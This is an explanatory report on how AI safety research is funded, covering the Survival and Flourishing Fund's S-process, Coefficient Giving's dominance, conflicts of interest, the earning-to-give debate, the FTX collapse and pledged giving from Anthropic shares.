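4. The software simulates many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments.

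In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software, reduces the arithmetic to two rules. People fund what they value most first, and when several want to fund the same thing, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, a donor might have $300,000 and two recommenders, Priya and Tom. If the donor values Priya's first $100,000 of choices above any of Tom's and rates the two equally after that, Priya directs $200,000 and Tom directs $100,000.

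Both like a testing lab best. Priya thinks it is the best use of money until it has $150,000, and Tom only until it has $90,000. They split the first $90,000 two to one, and Priya pays the remaining $60,000 alone. Both then want to give a training course $120,000, which they again split two to one. Priya has now spent everything, and Tom puts his last $30,000 into a policy paper that Priya doesn't care for.

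| Project | From Priya | From Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing lab | $120,000 | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Training course | $80,000 | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Policy paper | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

A committee that needed both votes would have rejected the paper, but under the S-process one enthusiast is enough. Something similar happened on a larger scale in the 2025 round, which had twelve recommenders, six on a main track and three each on tracks named Freedom and Fairness. The research program PIBBSS got $12,000 from the main track and $1,002,000 from Freedom, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. This method can fund unusual ideas that a cautious majority would reject, but it also gives one recommender's mistake more influence over the grants.

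The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million. About 28 percent of this was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors contribute. SFF hopes these pledges will bring in new donors and make grantees less dependent on its own process. Speculation grants sometimes exceeded the amount the recommenders later chose. For example, the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the recommenders settled on $289,000.

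Habryka is proud of the method, but in the podcast *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* he calls SFF risk averse and opinionated about the grants it allows. His own platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in 2026 with the same algorithm and several donors. No one can veto another donor's grants there, and under *Lightcone Commons* on the forum LessWrong he writes that he plans to drop the requirement for a speculation grant. Evaluators earn 2 percent of the money they direct, and the platform takes 3 percent. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round if other donors matched it, and Moskovitz offered about $5 million. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations by October 23, 2026.

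### Smaller funds

For most of the field's history, the Long-Term Future Fund also supported people who had an idea but no organization. It made over 820 grants from 2017 to 2026, worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The average grant was a little over $40,000, and many were too small for a large foundation to investigate. The fund's managers spent most of their time on other work in the field, on the theory that people who do research or run organizations judge such projects better than full-time grantmakers.

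The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026. Its head, Caleb Parikh, explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that other grantmakers had moved into the area and that the managers had better uses for their time. He also found the fund's legal home, the Centre for Effective Altruism, constraining. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to policy created legal or reputational risks for the Centre, and he noticed that he was adjusting which grants he would consider to suit it. He calls this a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, but not one he wanted to make himself. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team and about $1 million to start with, and its grants will typically be below $150,000.

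Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. It moves most of its money by recommending grants to the donors it advises. Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, gives budgets to "regrantors" who choose grants on their own, sometimes within days. It publishes everything. In 2025 it made 234 grants averaging roughly $26,000, for a total of about $6 million. That is more grants than the bulletin's compiler counted for Coefficient Giving, but less than 2 percent as much money.

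Small donors can get little independent advice on these funds. Giving What We Can relied on two funds for catastrophic risks, the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview is closing. It approached eight evaluators in 2026 to find replacements, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready for assessment. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* postpones assessing the others until early 2027.

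### What share comes from EA-linked donors

The funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave about $554 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave 72 percent of that. The share rises to 90 percent with Longview, Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare. It rises to 98 percent with SFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pool of several donors' money with looser links to effective altruism. Only Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is clearly outside effective altruism.

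These percentages are too high for the field as a whole because the bulletin covers funders that people in the AI safety community already know. They are also uncertain, since some money may appear in two rows and several entries are guesses. If funders missing from the list gave another $100 million, the EA-linked share would be between 76 and 83 percent. About 80 percent seems a sensible estimate for philanthropic money in 2025.

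The share will probably fall. The compiler expects the listed funders to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, of which 56 percent would come from Coefficient Giving. The largest new source outside the movement is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, at an estimated $250 million. That estimate is based on the foundation's announcements across several causes, and Longview's expected $350 million is extrapolated from half a year. Humanity AI, a group of ten foundations, has promised $500 million over five years and made its first $18.1 million in grants in May 2026 (Griffin 2026, *Humanity AI's First $18M*). It counts as an AI safety funder only if "AI safety" includes the effects of AI on civic life.

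Governments have begun to fund outside research, on a smaller scale. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has £27 million (about $35 million) for alignment research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is also a partner, so the money is not purely public. The project drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and chose a first group of 60. Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025 alone totaled more than four times the project's budget.

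Safety spending inside AI companies is harder to compare, because a company can count the same work as safety or as product development. Berger says that people he tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year in safety jobs at big AI companies. At $2 million per person, a hypothetical team of 100 would cost $200 million a year, excluding computing time, which is more than all of Coefficient Giving's technical grants in 2025. EA-linked donors dominate the funding of independent safety work, but they may well pay for only a minority of all safety work.

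### Dependence on one funder

A research group that loses Coefficient Giving's support has few other funders to turn to. SFF's largest listed recommendation in 2025 was about $2 million, to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. FAR.AI's grant was worth more than $9 million a year, and replacing it would have taken over a quarter of SFF's round. Enthusiasts can fund a small project, but a research agenda that needs a large laboratory depends heavily on whether one team of grantmakers finds it promising.

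Applicants know this, and some probably adapt. In its call for governance proposals, as reposted by Granted AI, Coefficient Giving said that applicants would likely improve their chances by being familiar with the broad perspective behind its grantmaking. Its suggested reading included an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI probably leads to an AI takeover. It also said it expected many strong applicants to hold views quite different from its staff's. Open Philanthropy had also said that it had no institutional view on AI and that its staff and grantees often disagreed.

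As far as outsiders can tell, staff do disagree, but people can argue about how a catastrophe would happen and still agree that catastrophes matter most. The governance call excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Donors are entitled to set such limits. In a field with many comparable funders, these limits would affect only those donors' own grantees, but when one funder supplies most of the money, they also influence what young researchers choose to study.

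Berger also warns against the "strategic funder" who thinks he has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. Yet the AI teams are getting closer to that role as they move towards designing projects and then finding founders for them. By contrast, the Transformative AI Fund's founders expect many of their best grants to go to projects they would never have thought to request.

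Coefficient Giving also points to its growing number of outside donors. Their money makes the organization less dependent on one couple's fortune, but the same staff still choose the grants. By contrast, Moskovitz's contribution to Lightcone Commons comes from that same fortune, but other people decide how to spend it. A researcher whose agenda Coefficient Giving's staff dislike benefits more from having different people choose grants than from having more donors.

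### Conflicts of interest

In a small field, the people who know enough to judge a project often know its founders. Berger discloses in a footnote to his praise of MATS that his wife joined the program as a research manager in December 2025. Readers can discount the praise accordingly, but they can't learn from the disclosure who decides on the next MATS grant.

SFF's use of working experts makes such overlaps almost unavoidable. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a recommender on the main track in 2025, and the round recommended $1,607,000 for his institute. Of this, $46,000 came from the main track and the rest came from the Freedom track, where he was not a recommender. This split makes it less likely that he steered money to his own employer, though recommenders on different tracks evaluated many of the same applications. Three of the twelve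 recommenders chose to stay anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their connections.

The Long-Term Future Fund's closure raised a similar problem. Parikh decided to distribute much of the remaining $3.7 million through Lightcone Commons, whose founder, Habryka, was one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its fees on the money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader welcomed the waiver but thought bias in where the money goes was more important, since many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing. The reader thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognized it. Publishing each evaluator's recommendations and ties to applicants would make the bias easier to recognize. SFF already partly discloses recommendations by listing what each track gave to each organization.

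### Why the money moves slowly

By 2026, donors were hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, much of it from new AI fortunes. Grantmakers disagreed about what was delaying the money. The Coefficient Giving recruiting post attributes the delay to a shortage of grantmakers, and says that when the organization hires one fewer, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

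A commenter who has evaluated grants for SFF found this puzzling. He could name five organizations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. SFF's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this is a good way to give, and that SFF should stop if it isn't.

A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving answered that a good organization may have a budget gap for several reasons. It may be looking for other funders, or its next project may fall below the funding bar. It may also have discovered a need soon after its last grant, or be waiting for an investigation that nobody has time to do. More staff would fix only the last two problems. The grantmaker added that, at least on one team, new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, work that SFF's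 evaluators hardly attempt.

Parikh doubts that hours of evaluation are the main constraint. He thinks the field more often overlooks important but unfashionable ideas, and that full-time grantmaking is a poor way to learn to recognize them. The Transformative AI Fund's founders think organizations are scarcest, because training programs produce researchers faster than anyone creates places for them to work. These explanations are compatible, but they would justify different spending: on grantmakers' salaries, on part-time evaluators with jobs in the field, or on first grants of $25,000 to people who might start something. A cheaper remedy came up in the discussion of the recruiting post. Coefficient Giving could tell SFF why it had passed over each applicant, so that SFF's evaluators would know which ones had fallen below the bar and which were still in the queue.

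## The argument for earning to give

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from one couple's fortune, but people on professional salaries can also fund important work instead of doing it themselves. Effective altruists call this earning to give. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people earn to give if they take a higher-paying job than they otherwise would have, believe the job is at worst morally neutral, and donate a large part of the extra income to highly effective organizations. They typically donate 20 to 50 percent of their salary.

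A nurse who gives generously isn't earning to give if she chose nursing for other reasons. Taking the 10% Pledge isn't the same as earning to give either, because people can keep the pledge in any career. Many 80,000 Hours staff have taken it while working for a charity.

Jeff Kaufman earned to give for years as a software engineer at Google. He and his wife, Julia Wise, pledged 30 percent of their income and often aimed for 50. By the end of 2022 they had given about $2 million over 13 years, half of it to charities that GiveWell recommended. Kaufman estimated that this half had saved about 200 lives.

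The idea of earning to give is older than effective altruism. In the 18th century, John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, told his followers to gain all they could without ruining their health or hurting their neighbours, and to save and give all they could. Friedrich Engels worked in textile manufacturing to support Karl Marx while Marx wrote *Das Kapital*. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), the philosopher Peter Unger suggested that academics who could earn far more in business should perhaps do so and donate most of the difference.

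### MacAskill's argument

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, set out the case in detail. He asked which career a person has most altruistic reason to choose, and left aside what she is obliged to do. His example is Sophie, a graduate who could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country for $50,000 a year. She could also take a lucrative job with expected earnings of $150,000, give away $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. MacAskill argues that she would do more good by giving, for these reasons:

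- Her gifts would pay for two charity workers, and she could only be one.
- She could fund the best charity she knows of, but might not be able to get a job there.
- She could redirect her gifts if new evidence changed her mind, while changing fields in mid-career is hard.
- The charity could replace her as a worker more easily than anyone could replace her as a donor.

The last reason became known as the replaceability argument:

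1. Charity jobs are competitive. If Sophie turns hers down, the charity will hire someone nearly as good.
2. Lucrative jobs are competitive too. If she turns down the bank, the bank will hire someone else.
3. The other banker would give away little, and seldom to the best charities.
4. By working for the charity, Sophie therefore adds only the difference between her work and her replacement's. By giving, she adds nearly the full value of her gifts.

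For example, if Sophie would save ten lives a week as a charity worker and her replacement would save nine, her taking the job saves one additional life a week.

MacAskill multiplies these advantages. He guesses that a typical graduate could fund two workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she would have joined, and that half the good she did in a charity job would have happened anyway. Giving would then do 40 times as much good as taking the charity job. He calls the figures conservative, but the factor of ten applies only to people who can't get a job at one of the best charities, and for those who can, the estimate falls to four times as much good.

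### A salary or a safety job

Let *D* be the good a person's gifts would do, *V* what she would achieve in direct work, and *R* what her replacement would achieve in the same post. On this argument, she should earn to give if *D* is greater than *V* − *R*, the good she would add by taking the post herself.

Suppose a software engineer can either earn $300,000 a year at a technology company and give $120,000 of it to an AI safety lab, or work at the lab for $100,000 a year. If one point is the progress the lab normally makes with an extra $1,000, her gift is worth 120 points. Suppose her own work there would be worth 400 points a year. All these numbers are invented.

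| Situation | Her work minus her replacement's | Her gift | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong runner-up, worth 370 points | 30 | 120 | Give |
| Weaker runner-up, worth 200 points | 200 | 120 | Work at the lab |
| No suitable runner-up | 300 | 120 | Work at the lab |
| Weaker runner-up, and money is so scarce that each dollar does twice as much | 200 | 240 | Give |

The lab would pay either candidate the same salary, so salary doesn't affect the comparison between them. If the alternative is to hire nobody, the lab would keep the $100,000, which reduces her advantage from 400 points to 300.

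In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), Benjamin Todd describes a field as short of a particular talent if one more paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. His team asked four biomedical professors how much money a year they would give up for an outstanding colleague. The lowest answer was about £100,000, and two were in the millions. The sample was very small, and the professors were valuing exceptional researchers, so most applicants shouldn't assume these figures apply to them.

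80,000 Hours suggests that applicants put the same question to employers. Someone who could donate $30,000 a year might ask whether the organization would prefer the money or her work. The answer is useful but covers only what the money would do at that organization, and she may know of a better place to give it.

### Would someone else do the job?

The people who had popularized the first premise later questioned it. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd conceded that the organization had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view, in which a worker's direct impact is typically near zero. In practice, an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the runner-up may be much worse. Todd apologized because the argument may have discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

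The replacement would also have done other work if she had not been hired. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, a thesis written three years before the apology, had already criticized the simple comparison for ignoring the resulting chain of replacements. Suppose the engineer takes the lab job, and the strong runner-up goes to a second safety group, where her work is worth 250 points. She displaces a third person, who would have produced 130 points there and now leaves the field. Together, the two groups produce 650 points. Had the engineer chosen the technology company, the runner-up would have produced 370 points at the lab and the third person 130 at the second group, or 500 in all. Taking the lab job therefore adds 150 points, not 30, which is more than the 120 from her gift. A fair comparison should also subtract what the people hired with her gift would have produced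 elsewhere.

The best applicant for a job can be hard to replace even when the queue is long, though many applicants assume that a long queue makes them replaceable. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulates this by drawing applicants at random and comparing the best two. If ability follows a normal distribution, as height roughly does, the gap between them shrinks as the pool grows and levels off at about 0.3 standard deviations. If ability follows a log-normal distribution, as incomes roughly do, a few people are far better than the rest. With enough variation, the gap grows as more people apply, because a larger pool is more likely to contain someone exceptional.

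The result depends on how much ability varies. In the log-normal simulation, when the logarithm of ability had a standard deviation of 0.4, the gap stayed constant as the pool grew. 80,000 Hours doesn't know which distribution fits real jobs, and mentions some evidence that output is normally distributed even among doctors. Errors in assessing applicants shrink the gaps further. The gaps are also much smaller when an employer hires many people at once. In the log-normal simulation, the tenth and eleventh candidates differed by only a twentieth as much as the top two. A training program that admits a hundred people therefore loses little if its last choice declines, while a small lab looking for one research director may be unable to replace its first choice.

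The claim that the next banker would give little is easier to accept, since very few people donate 30 percent of their income. But a donor's gift can be replaceable too. If Coefficient Giving would have covered a lab's budget anyway, her gift mainly frees that money for Coefficient Giving's next choice. She adds more if she finds a project that large funders would have missed.

### Harmful jobs and the rule against them

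MacAskill also made the bolder claim that it is often better to earn and give through a morally controversial job than through a lower-paid one that harms nobody. His examples include oil engineering, the arms industry and some financial trading. He excludes what he calls reprehensible careers, such as contract killing and drug dealing. He argues that if Sophie refused a job at an oil company, someone else would take it and the company would emit as much carbon dioxide as before. On this view, nobody is worse off because she took the job, and the people her gifts help are better off.

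A trader who speculates on wheat is a harder case, because she may hurt different people from those her replacement would have hurt. MacAskill thinks her choice can still be right if she doesn't intend the harm and her gifts do much more good. He points to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis, spent his earnings on saving 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran his factories inefficiently. But a trader who passes up profitable trades because they hurt people will earn less and may lose her job, leaving her less to give.

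MacAskill's claim that controversial jobs pay more because fewer people want them is in tension with his defence of taking one, which assumes that plenty of other people would take it instead. Both can be true if employers pay more than they need to fill the posts. But an employer that struggles to find staff will do less harm if one more candidate refuses.

Other objections concern the worker's integrity. Bernard Williams imagined a man named George who opposes chemical weapons and could take a job making them, knowing that a more zealous person will take it if he doesn't. Williams thought George had a strong reason to refuse. MacAskill grants this but replies that many young people have no such deep commitment against a particular industry, and that others may misunderstand their own commitments. A campaigner who avoids oil companies because she wants less climate change might serve that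 aim better by joining one and funding climate work. He cites Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but showed integrity by staying to fund Marx. The reply works for people whose deepest commitment is to a result, but not for someone who is committed to not making weapons herself.

80,000 Hours no longer defends taking harmful jobs to earn to give, even if the donations seem to outweigh the damage. In its 2015 correction, Todd pointed out that if half the harm would have happened anyway, the other half could still be large. He added that it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so. 80,000 Hours now says to earn to give only in neutral or beneficial jobs, and to avoid conduct in those jobs that seems clearly wrong by ordinary standards. It warns that people who think they are an exception almost certainly aren't. It illustrates the danger with Sam Bankman-Fried,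 the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom it had once featured as an example of earning to give.

This rule makes sense even for someone who judges acts only by their results. The trader's donations are easy to count, but the harm she causes may be spread over thousands of strangers, and she has a financial interest in underestimating it.

### Fading values and the system that creates fortunes

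The columnist David Brooks objected in 2013 that people who take jobs in finance to help the poor may gradually lose the wish to help. MacAskill takes this seriously, along with the risks that altruists will burn out in jobs they dislike or fail to get lucrative ones. He suggests that they make their intentions public, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. They could also test the career for a year or two.

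If only one donor in twenty stopped each year, the average donor would give for about 16 of the next 30 years, so assuming that everyone gives for all 30 would nearly double the estimated donations. Direct workers leave too, and a fair comparison would allow for both. 80,000 Hours says it was very worried about donors giving up when it began, but has since seen many people keep their promises for years. This is encouraging, though people who stop giving may also stop talking to 80,000 Hours. It considers corruption a small worry for accountants and doctors, but a much larger one for people who try to become extremely rich, because they may be tempted to protect their fortunes by unethical means.

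Critics on the left object that lucrative careers sustain the unjust system that makes charity necessary. MacAskill admits that his argument depends on extreme inequality. By the estimates he cites, the richest tenth of the world's people received 57 percent of its income and held 85 percent of its wealth. He wants to change this, and says his conclusion would not hold in the world he is aiming for. 80,000 Hours adds that someone who gives away half her salary also shows dissatisfaction with how the system distributes money.

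One graduate's refusal to join an investment bank will hardly weaken it, so the objection has little force against her choice. It has more force against a movement that sends talented graduates into banking and tells them they are doing good, because the movement might make the industry more respectable. The replaceability argument doesn't address this, since it compares one worker with the next applicant and assumes that the industry and its reputation stay the same.

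### How the advice changed

80,000 Hours originally used earning to give as its main marketing idea. By July 2015, MacAskill thought this may have been a mistake. He regretted not foreseeing how memorable the idea would be, or how often people would mistake it for the organization's whole message. He asked three colleagues what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, open to any career, should aim to earn to give in the long term. Their answers and his own ranged from 10 to 20 percent (80,000 Hours, 2015).

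Several reasons for the lower figure concerned money that was already available or expected. Some people who earned to give could each pay several salaries, and Good Ventures planned to spend most of its billions over the next 30 to 40 years. MacAskill also noticed that some people would take a high-earning job but not a career in charity or research. If they supplied the donations, people open to any career should choose something more neglected.

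Todd developed the case that November in a piece for 80,000 Hours, with AI safety as one of his examples. Elon Musk had given $10 million for research, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it thought was enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy people who wanted to fund such research but thought there were too few good researchers. Training took years, so higher salaries wouldn't quickly produce more.

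He also gave a more general reason for the shortage. A donor can check whether a charity has delivered its malaria nets, but she can't easily tell whether a researcher is making progress on a vague question about future AI. She therefore needs researchers who share her aims, and there are few of them. This helps explain why money alone didn't solve the problem, but it also means funders partly created the shortage by wanting people who thought as they did. Todd listed the staff that effective altruist organizations needed, and added that all of them should have "an effective altruist mindset".

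A forum post from the same period disagreed, arguing that 50 to 80 percent of members should earn to give in the long run, since the Against Malaria Foundation needed only a couple of staff but could use millions of dollars. Todd replied that GiveWell had chosen that charity because it needed money more than people. But he accepted that cash transfers to the very poor could absorb huge sums, and thought campaigns against factory farming lacked money more than staff.

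The slogan about "talent gaps" caused confusion, and 80,000 Hours later explained that fields rarely lack talent in general and usually lack particular skills. MacAskill had warned in 2015 that small fields such as AI safety might grow until they needed money again. That seems to have happened to some extent, since Coefficient Giving's technical team concluded in 2025 that the field was short of both money and people.

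Today 80,000 Hours says that earning to give is usually not the best way to have an impact, but that many people should consider it. It suits those who:

- are a much better fit for a high-paying job than for direct work;
- already have such a job and don't want to leave;
- want to build skills in business before moving to direct work;
- are unsure which problem matters most; or
- care about a problem where money is scarcer than people.

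It also recommends judging other careers against the donations a person could make. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting pandemics early through wastewater. He still gives a significant share of his income but now expects to do most of his good through his work.

### Giving now or later

In December 2025, Kaufman argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors should consider giving sooner because Anthropic's employees might soon give away very large sums. In his example, he has $200,000 to give, and others will give his preferred charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. Giving all his money now, instead of splitting it evenly between the two years, would raise the charity's budget this year from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, or 9 percent, and lower next year's from $10.1 million to $10 million, or about 1 percent.

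If returns diminish logarithmically, as 80,000 Hours thinks most likely, that $100,000 does almost nine times as much good this year. An organization that gets money early also has time to hire and train people, so it can use larger gifts well later. Kaufman normally gives half his income, and he was considering giving some of his savings too.

He acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, and that its staff might have to wait years to sell their shares or might support other causes. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* raised the further possibility that they would lose interest in giving or put it off. Anthropic has since gone public, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kaufman's reasoning therefore still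 applies to donors deciding what to give in late 2026.

This argument is less persuasive if other funders have acted on the same forecast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected that the listed funders' giving would rise from about $554 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026. If returns are logarithmic and nothing else changes, a dollar would have done about three times as much good in 2025 as in 2026. Someone who waited until late 2026 has missed part of the advantage of giving early, though she could still gain if giving rises steeply again.

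The argument is stronger for people who already have savings than for people who still have to earn them. A student who takes a high-paying job in 2026 to fund AI safety will earn most of the money she gives years after Anthropic's staff can start donating. Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving expects that earning to give will become relatively less valuable. He thinks it is a good time to move into direct work, especially by founding organizations that could use large donations well.

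Anschell's advice assumes that the new donors will fund the causes a person cares about. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, are unlikely to receive much of the money from Anthropic shares. A PauseAI supporter therefore has little reason to hurry to donate, and her donations may be as valuable to the group in 2030 as they are now.

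## Giving from fortunes made at FTX and Anthropic

Kaufman gave away about $2 million over 13 years, mostly from a programmer's salary. Sam Bankman-Fried and the founders of Anthropic promised thousands of times as much, from stakes in companies whose value could grow many times over or fall to nothing. Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. Most of what was promised at Anthropic is in shares that their owners can't sell or give away until 2027.

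### How Bankman-Fried came to fund AI safety

Bankman-Fried was a physics student at MIT who worried about factory-farmed animals when MacAskill met him for lunch and suggested earning to give. He took a job at Jane Street, a Wall Street trading firm, and donated about half his salary. In 2017 he left, worked briefly for the Centre for Effective Altruism, and started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research. Some of Alameda's first staff and money came from the movement. He opened the FTX exchange in 2019. By early 2022 he was worth more than $20 billion on paper and said he would give nearly all of it away.

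That February, FTX's charitable arm launched the Future Fund to support work on the long-run future. Nick Beckstead ran it, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser. The fund planned to spend at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's AI budget had been under $30 million two years earlier. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI, pandemics and other causes. It gave more than a hundred people budgets to grant as they saw fit, a method Manifund later adopted.

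The FTX Future Fund's AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022, according to FTX's bankruptcy lawyers. The fund also offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its staff's minds about AI. The staff estimated a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. An entrant who moved that estimate below 3 percent or above 75 percent could win the top prize. The fund collapsed seven weeks after announcing the contest. Open Philanthropy ran its own version in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes.

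### The collapse and the attempt to recover the money

In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them because it had secretly let Alameda use their money, and about $8 billion was missing. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10 and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

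The missing deposits came to about fifty times what the Future Fund had committed. Under the bankruptcy plan, customers were due to recover what their accounts were worth in dollars at the time of the collapse, plus interest, but they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

Organizations that had already received grants could lose them too. American bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate, the body that gathers its assets for creditors, recover some payments the company made while insolvent if the company got nothing of similar value in return. Donors usually don't, so even a charity that had acted honestly could have to repay a grant. Effective Ventures agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its affiliates in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged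 to FTX's customers and creditors.

FTX's assets included a stake in Anthropic, in which Alameda had invested $500 million in April 2022. The stake was about 8 percent of the company when the FTX estate sold it. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a page on a marketplace for private company shares, reports that the estate sold its position in 2024 for $884 million. That sum appears to cover only the first two-thirds of the shares, and a second sale raised about $450 million more.

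The first sale implied that Anthropic was worth about $17 billion. By December 2026, the company was worth nearly a hundred times as much. New share issues would have diluted FTX's stake had it been kept, but it would probably still have been worth tens of billions of dollars. The rise in value doesn't vindicate Bankman-Fried, because FTX's customers never agreed to bear his investment risks.

### Whether the doctrine contributed to the fraud

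Bankman-Fried had explained his attitude to risk publicly in March 2022, when the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51 percent chance of doubling the Earth's value and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2 percent, so ten rounds raise it by 22 percent, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about one in 840. His answer shared Beckstead's assumption of risk neutrality but had none of the restraint Beckstead recommended.

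Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted into utilitarianism. She said the only moral rule he thought mattered was to maximize utility. Ellison and Nishad Singh, another executive who pleaded guilty, were also effective altruists, which makes it harder to argue that the affair was just one man using the movement as cover.

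The movement also gave him credibility. Time magazine reported in 2023 that former colleagues began warning the movement's leaders in 2018 about his honesty and recklessness. The warnings couldn't have been about fraud at FTX, which didn't exist yet, but they were a good reason to look harder at him before 80,000 Hours and others held him up as a model.

MacAskill and 80,000 Hours, however, had both published warnings against doing serious wrong to achieve a good result, well before FTX collapsed. Bankman-Fried's bets were also poor by the standards that many effective altruists use to compare causes. Suppose he has $500 million for a field, other donors have another $500 million in total, and the good done grows with the logarithm of the field's budget. If he gambles his half on double or nothing, winning would raise the budget by half and losing would cut it by half, but the loss would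 do more harm than the win would do good. He should refuse the bet unless his chance of winning is above 63 percent, even before counting the harm to customers and to the movement's reputation.

Sam Bankman-Fried may not have believed in the doctrine. Days after FTX collapsed, a Vox reporter asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, and he largely agreed, though he later disputed how people had read the exchange. Many financiers have misused customers' money without holding any theory of ethics.

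There is a strong case that effective altruism helped Bankman-Fried, since it supplied early staff and a flattering explanation of why he wanted to be rich. It is harder to argue that it caused the fraud, because nobody can show that he would have been honest without it. Ellison's testimony makes it plausible, though, that expected-value reasoning helped him excuse what he did. MacAskill had stated limits on such reasoning, but they had little practical effect because nobody in the movement was responsible for checking whether its biggest new donor observed them.

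### What effective altruist organizations changed

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Effective Ventures said the investigators found no evidence that its staff or trustees had known about the fraud. It published a summary but kept the full report private. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards in 2023. It also began to turn its projects into separate charities, so a legal claim against one would no longer threaten the rest.

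A small group in the movement also recommended better whistleblowing channels and clearer policies on conflicts of interest, but had no power to impose them. Some members wanted a public inquiry into what leaders had known about Bankman-Fried's character and why the warnings had made so little difference, but the main organizations didn't commission one. The Mintz investigation covered a narrower question, so it couldn't settle whether the movement had been careless.

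Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a research charity for wild animals, says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by WFTV. But AI safety still seems to rely heavily on Coefficient Giving, which supplied most of the field's philanthropic money in 2025.

### Anthropic's three channels of giving

Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, as a student in 2010, according to the Turkish daily Takvim (*Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu*, 2026). Bankman-Fried was the 1,888th. But Anthropic's founders are an imperfect example of earning to give, because they set out to build AI and influence its development, and their fortunes were a by-product. 80,000 Hours' definition also requires the job to be "at worst morally neutral", and people who want AI development halted would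 deny that building AI is.

The Anthropic money has a sounder source than Bankman-Fried's. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations of legitimately earned shares as the FTX estate had clawed back grants. It is much less certain what the shares will be worth when they reach a charity. They began trading on November 19, 2026, reached $115.10 that day and fell to $73.85 within a week, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. They then rose to a record $122.18 on December 3.

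Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, uses the company's S-1 (the document it filed before selling shares to the public) and the attached plan documents to separate the promised giving into three channels.

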